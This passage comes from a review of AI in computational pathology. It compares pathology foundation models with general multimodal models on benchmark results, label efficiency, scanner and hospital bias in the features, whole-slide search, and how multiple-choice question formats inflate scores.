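Chen and colleagues found that features from models pretrained on tissue images outperformed features from a model pretrained on ordinary photographs in most of the nine tasks, regardless of the method used to combine the tiles. Yan and colleagues report accuracy above 95% in 47 of 112 tasks, including identifying the type of a lymphoma. The count of 112 is a little inflated because it includes distinguishing a tissue slide from an everyday photograph.

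The larger gain is probably that foundation models need fewer labels. In the international expert review *Computational Pathology in the Era of Emerging Foundation and Agentic AI*, Da, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider this their main value. They think models built for one task are still competitive when the task is narrow and labels are plentiful, and that these models need much less computing power. Foundation models therefore most help a laboratory that can find 30 examples of a tumor but not 3,000.

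The most impressive result comes from *One state, many questions* (Ge and Qiu, 2026), which tested PRISM2, a foundation model that links slides to the wording of pathology reports, on the CAMELYON16 lymph node test. The model received only text prompts and had not been trained on labeled metastases from that collection. Its AUC was 0.968, about the same as the 0.966 of a pathologist who had spent 30 hours on the same slides. This is good evidence that broad pretraining carries over to slides from a new source, but it doesn't cover frozen sections or patients who have had chemotherapy.

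Another foundation model, TITAN, reached only 0.825 on the same test. Ge and Qiu also built their own model, Opsis-S, on the foundation model Virchow2. It separated slides with a deposit over 2 mm from clean slides with an AUC of 0.992, but its AUC was only 0.759 for slides with smaller deposits, which are as hard to find as they were in 2017.

### Benchmarks drawn from the same archives

Public benchmarks can overstate how well foundation models perform. Al-Asi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Pathology Foundation Models*, a Mayo Clinic review, that the Cancer Genome Atlas is still the most widely used public collection, and that more than 80% of its patients have European ancestry. If a developer pretrained a model on the same archive that supplies the test slides, its training data already included those slides, though without their labels. Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent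 this. PathBench, for example, uses private slides from ten hospitals for its 64 tasks.

The collection also differs from routine work in ways that affect every model tested on it. Chen and colleagues list its high share of tumor, older scans with poor detail, and reliance on frozen tissue. Scores on public sets also depend on who runs the test. In one paper they cite, the method DS-MIL scored 0.894 on CAMELYON16 and MIL-RNN scored 0.806. In a second paper, MIL-RNN scored higher, at 0.889 to 0.818. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (2024) had already described the risk of leakage and selective reporting when models are tested on few datasets.

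Ge and Qiu tested how the final model performs on cancers missing from its labeled training cases. On slides from the Cancer Genome Atlas, an attention classifier on Virchow2 features identified the correct cancer type out of 32 on 93.3% of slides. They split the slides by patient, not by hospital, so hospital-specific cues may have helped. They also tested on four cancer types left out of training, using items that pathologists report for many cancers, such as grade and dead tissue. Accuracy fell, and on five of the eight items Opsis-S did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer. The foundation model's training on a wide range of tissue didn't make up for the narrower set of labeled cases used to train the final model.

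### Features that still identify the hospital

Howard and colleagues showed in 2021 that an ordinary network can recognize which hospital a slide came from. Foundation models can too. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes an evaluation by de Jong and colleagues of ten public models. For nine of them, the features predicted the medical center with 93–99% accuracy, and misclassified tissue tended to be mistaken for another type from the same center.

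PathoROB, a benchmark covering 34 medical centers, measures this with a robustness index. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes the index as a measure of whether tissue type or medical center dominates when similar tiles group together. As a simplified example, if the tiles with features most like those of a tumor tile include 80 tumor tiles from other centers and 20 normal tiles from the same center, the index is 0.8. At 0.5, tissue type and center influence the grouping equally. Scores for 20 foundation models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*. Accuracy still dropped between centers after stain correction and statistical adjustment of the features.

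Researchers disagree about whether larger models will solve the problem. The 20-model evaluation found that models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692). *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides scanned on different machines, which found that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining reliably predicted robustness. Both findings could be right if the trend has many exceptions. A laboratory can still check a model's robustness before choosing it, because the ranking of models seems fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored 20 models on three benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed closely (a correlation of about 0.90).

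The same-slide study also found that changing the scanner could shift the models' scores while leaving the AUC almost unchanged. Suppose every score drops by 0.2 on a new scanner. The ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but a cancer that used to score 0.6 now falls below a cutoff of 0.5. Ge and Qiu found a similar problem on CAMELYON16, where Opsis-S ranked small areas with tumor above areas without it very well (an AUC of 0.951) but classified half of the areas with tumor as containing no tumor cells.

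Pretraining probably leaves these traces because all the crops from one tile share a scanner and a batch of dye, so a student model that encodes the dye can match its teacher more easily. Developers vary the colors to discourage this, but slides from different hospitals also differ in texture. One remedy, which needs no diagnoses, is to scan the same tissue on several machines and train the model to represent matching spots similarly. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar step while training the final classifier. These methods need slides that have been scanned many times, and they address only the differences among the scanners and stains chosen. The skin cancer model from Gothenburg that missed clearly visible tumors in Nijmegen was also built on a foundation model.

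### Smears, blood and rare tumors

Al-Asi and colleagues think cytology, frozen sections, transplant biopsies and rare tumors remain especially hard for current models. A smear contains loose cells and thick clusters at different depths, so a scanner must photograph it at several focal levels to get everything sharp, but most foundation models learned from slides scanned at one level. Diagnosing blood disorders depends heavily on other tests, such as counting cells by their surface proteins and examining chromosomes, but the pretraining data contain almost none of those results.

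Yan and colleagues did include cervical cells and fluid from around the lungs among their tests, and their lymphoma results were strong. But tests of lymphoma typing use slides that someone has already identified as lymphoma. In an ordinary laboratory, the pathologist must first recognize that a swollen node is a lymphoma.

Foundation models linked to text could also help with rare tumors by searching a hospital's archive for past cases that look like the one on the screen, an approach Da and colleagues describe that leaves the diagnosis to the pathologist. Dippel and colleagues' anomaly detector likewise flagged rare disease without naming it. A model's own confidence is a weaker safeguard. When Ge and Qiu tested Opsis-S on organs missing from its training data, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.3%, and low confidence separated unfamiliar organs from familiar ones with an AUC of only 0.69.

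### General models shown a chosen field

For *EviPathBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten pathologists marked the informative regions on 1,822 slides and described what each showed. The researchers then gave general models one marked region and four written findings, and asked which finding matched. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 63.5% of the time, and pathologists 93.6%. When the task was to match one finding to one of four images, the figures were 67.7% and 92.3%. When the models received the findings as text instead of images, the best of them reached the right conclusion 93.4% of the time, against 96.6% for pathologists. So the models were weaker at reading the tissue than at reasoning about it once someone had described it.

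Newer models are better at recognizing simple features. Ge and Qiu showed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol single tiles of breast cancer and asked about necrosis (dead tissue). The models' AUCs were 0.97 and 0.91, respectively.

*CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler findings on 195 cases, using several fields from each that pathologists had selected for teaching. Four proprietary models judged written statements about the tissue correctly 83–93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the images raised the scores by 10 to 20 points, so the models must have scored at least 64% without them, using clues in the wording of the statements or the way they fit together.

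### General models given the whole slide

Searching a slide is harder to test, and results depend heavily on the setup. In *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025), Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues let GPT-5 pan and zoom around a slide for up to 20 steps and then name the cancer from 30 types. It was right 32.3% of the time, compared with 88.8% for TITAN. Accuracy was 26.5% when regions were picked at random, so GPT-5's own choices helped a little. A pathologist who read 28 of its transcripts from a harder, open-ended version of the task found that it often settled on an early guess and reinterpreted contrary findings to fit.

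Some of the same researchers then showed that much of the shortfall came from how people fed slides to these models. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ways of feeding them. The usual method was to send 30 small tiles separately and combine the answers by vote, which covers about 0.4 square millimeters of tissue. Sending 20 large tiles at lower magnification in one request covers about 16 square millimeters. With the best settings for each task, GPT-5's score on identifying cancer type rose from 15.1% to 43.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 63.0% with the 20 large tiles. Gemini's score was higher than GPT-5's when GPT-5 chose where to look on the slide, even though the researchers picked Gemini's tiles at random.

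Random tiles work for identifying cancer type because tumor covers much of a typical slide in the Cancer Genome Atlas, but they would seldom include a 0.3 mm metastasis. Prostate grading depends on finding and comparing growth patterns, and GPT-5 scored no higher than 31% on it in any setting, with six possible grades.

Liao and colleagues directly tested whether models could locate a finding described in words. They asked each model to draw a box around the finding and scored its overlap with the pathologist's box from 0 to 1. No model averaged above 0.09 at any magnification. A rule that always chose the center of the search area scored 0.25–0.28 at the two higher magnifications.

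The result of their other search test looks even worse, but it should be interpreted with care. The model rated every region at low magnification, kept the six highest-rated, and repeated this inside those regions at two higher magnifications. The table shows the share of all tumor-bearing regions that the model reached on 45 breast cancer slides.

| Who rated the regions | Low magnification | Middle | High |
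|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 30.7% | 9.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.8% | 19.9% | 2.2% |
| A perfect rater | 67.1% | 24.7% | 3.0% |

Gemini's 2.2% at high magnification is respectable, about three-quarters of the 3.0% that a rater who knew exactly where the tumor was would have reached. Even that maximum is low because the procedure keeps too few regions to cover a large tumor. Gemini also took 47 minutes per slide, while a pathologist usually takes a few minutes at most.

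The newest models can do much better with more flexible tools. In *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents received whole CAMELYON16 slides and a computer on which they could crop, zoom and write their own image-processing code. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each passed nine of ten tumor-marking tasks. Passing required an F1 score of at least 0.90, so they had to find nearly all the tumor tiles and include few clean ones. The claim that general models can't search a slide is therefore out of date. But ten slides is a small test, and the results are compatible with a true pass rate of 60%. The F1 score is also meaningful only on slides that contain tumor, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the agents would raise on clean nodes, and most sentinel nodes are clean.

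A model that can find an obvious tumor may still be unable to answer the questions in a pathology report. Ge and Qiu asked models including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol 189 such questions about 29 breast cancer slides. When the models chose their own views of the slide, Opus 5.5 answered 61% correctly and GPT-6 Sol 59%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 67%. Both models had recognized necrosis well in a single tile, but they couldn't reliably tell from a whole slide what the report would say.

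The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models, because the report covers the whole specimen and they were given only one slide from it. They also had no information on how often pathologists report each finding, which is all that the most-common-answer rule uses. When the same models could query Opsis-S, which was trained on thousands of other slides and their reports, they reached 78–79%. For now, general models may therefore be most useful for choosing what to ask a specialized model that analyzes the tissue.

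### Ten options or none

A multiple-choice question gives the model a prepared set of labels that always includes the right answer. In *CaseScope*, the best proprietary model picked the right diagnosis from ten options in 78.3% of the 436 teaching cases. The researchers then repeated each question ten times with the options in different orders and counted only the cases a model got right every time. The best score fell to 61.7%. The best open model, whose weights anyone can download, fell from 50.6% to 17.9%. Wrong answers tended to be the disease's classic look-alike, and telling the two apart is where a pathologist would most want help.

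Removing the answer options makes the task even harder. On medical questions in general, not just pathology, *ROUNDS* (2026) reports average accuracy of 76.9% with options and 57.0% without.

Open-ended scores can be somewhat too low. Zhang and colleagues also asked for diagnoses without giving options, and found that their automatic scoring was stricter than blinded human grading of the same answers. They expected the routine stain alone to settle the diagnosis in only 194 of the 436 cases, and a pathologist would have ordered more stains for many of the others. Even so, a developer who wants to know how a model will do in a laboratory should use the open-ended score, because pathologists don't get a list of ten possible diagnoses with each specimen.

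The question format can also change which model looks best. *PathOPEN* (2026) compared six models on pathology images. Patho-R1, a model trained for pathology, came first on multiple-choice questions but fifth on open-ended ones. A hospital choosing a product by multiple-choice scores could pick the wrong one.

### Which faults do they ease?

| | Preselected regions | Narrow labels | Unrepresentative cases |
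|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model with a trained classifier | Mostly eased | Not eased | Partly eased |
| Foundation model prompted with text | Mostly eased | Partly eased | Partly eased |
| General model shown a chosen field | Not eased | Mostly eased | Unknown |
| General model searching the slide | Partly eased | Mostly eased | Unknown |

Foundation models account for only some of the improvements in the first column. Multiple-instance learning had already removed the need for outlines, and the better features from foundation models mainly let it work with fewer slides. Subtle lesions remain difficult even with foundation models, as the results on atypical ductal hyperplasia showed.

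Text prompts let a user add a new diagnosis to the label set without retraining the model, but accuracy varies a lot. In Ge and Qiu's test on 32 cancer types, TITAN prompted this way was right 87.7% of the time and PRISM2 70.7%. On the eight report items, TITAN did better than always giving the most common answer on only three, and PRISM2 on only five. General models have the least restricted labels, since they can name any disease they have learned about or answer that the diagnosis is uncertain.

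The last column matters most for practice and has the least evidence. Al-Asi and colleagues note that most foundation models lack prospective studies at several hospitals, though EAGLE's silent trial shows that such a study is feasible. The tests of general models used teaching cases, atlas figures or public research slides, and none used consecutive specimens from a laboratory. *CaseScope*'s 436 teaching cases cover 390 diagnoses, while a few common findings account for most of a laboratory's stomach and colon biopsies. A general model might do better on routine work than on that collection because most of the diagnoses would be common, or worse because nobody would have picked out the clearest fields.
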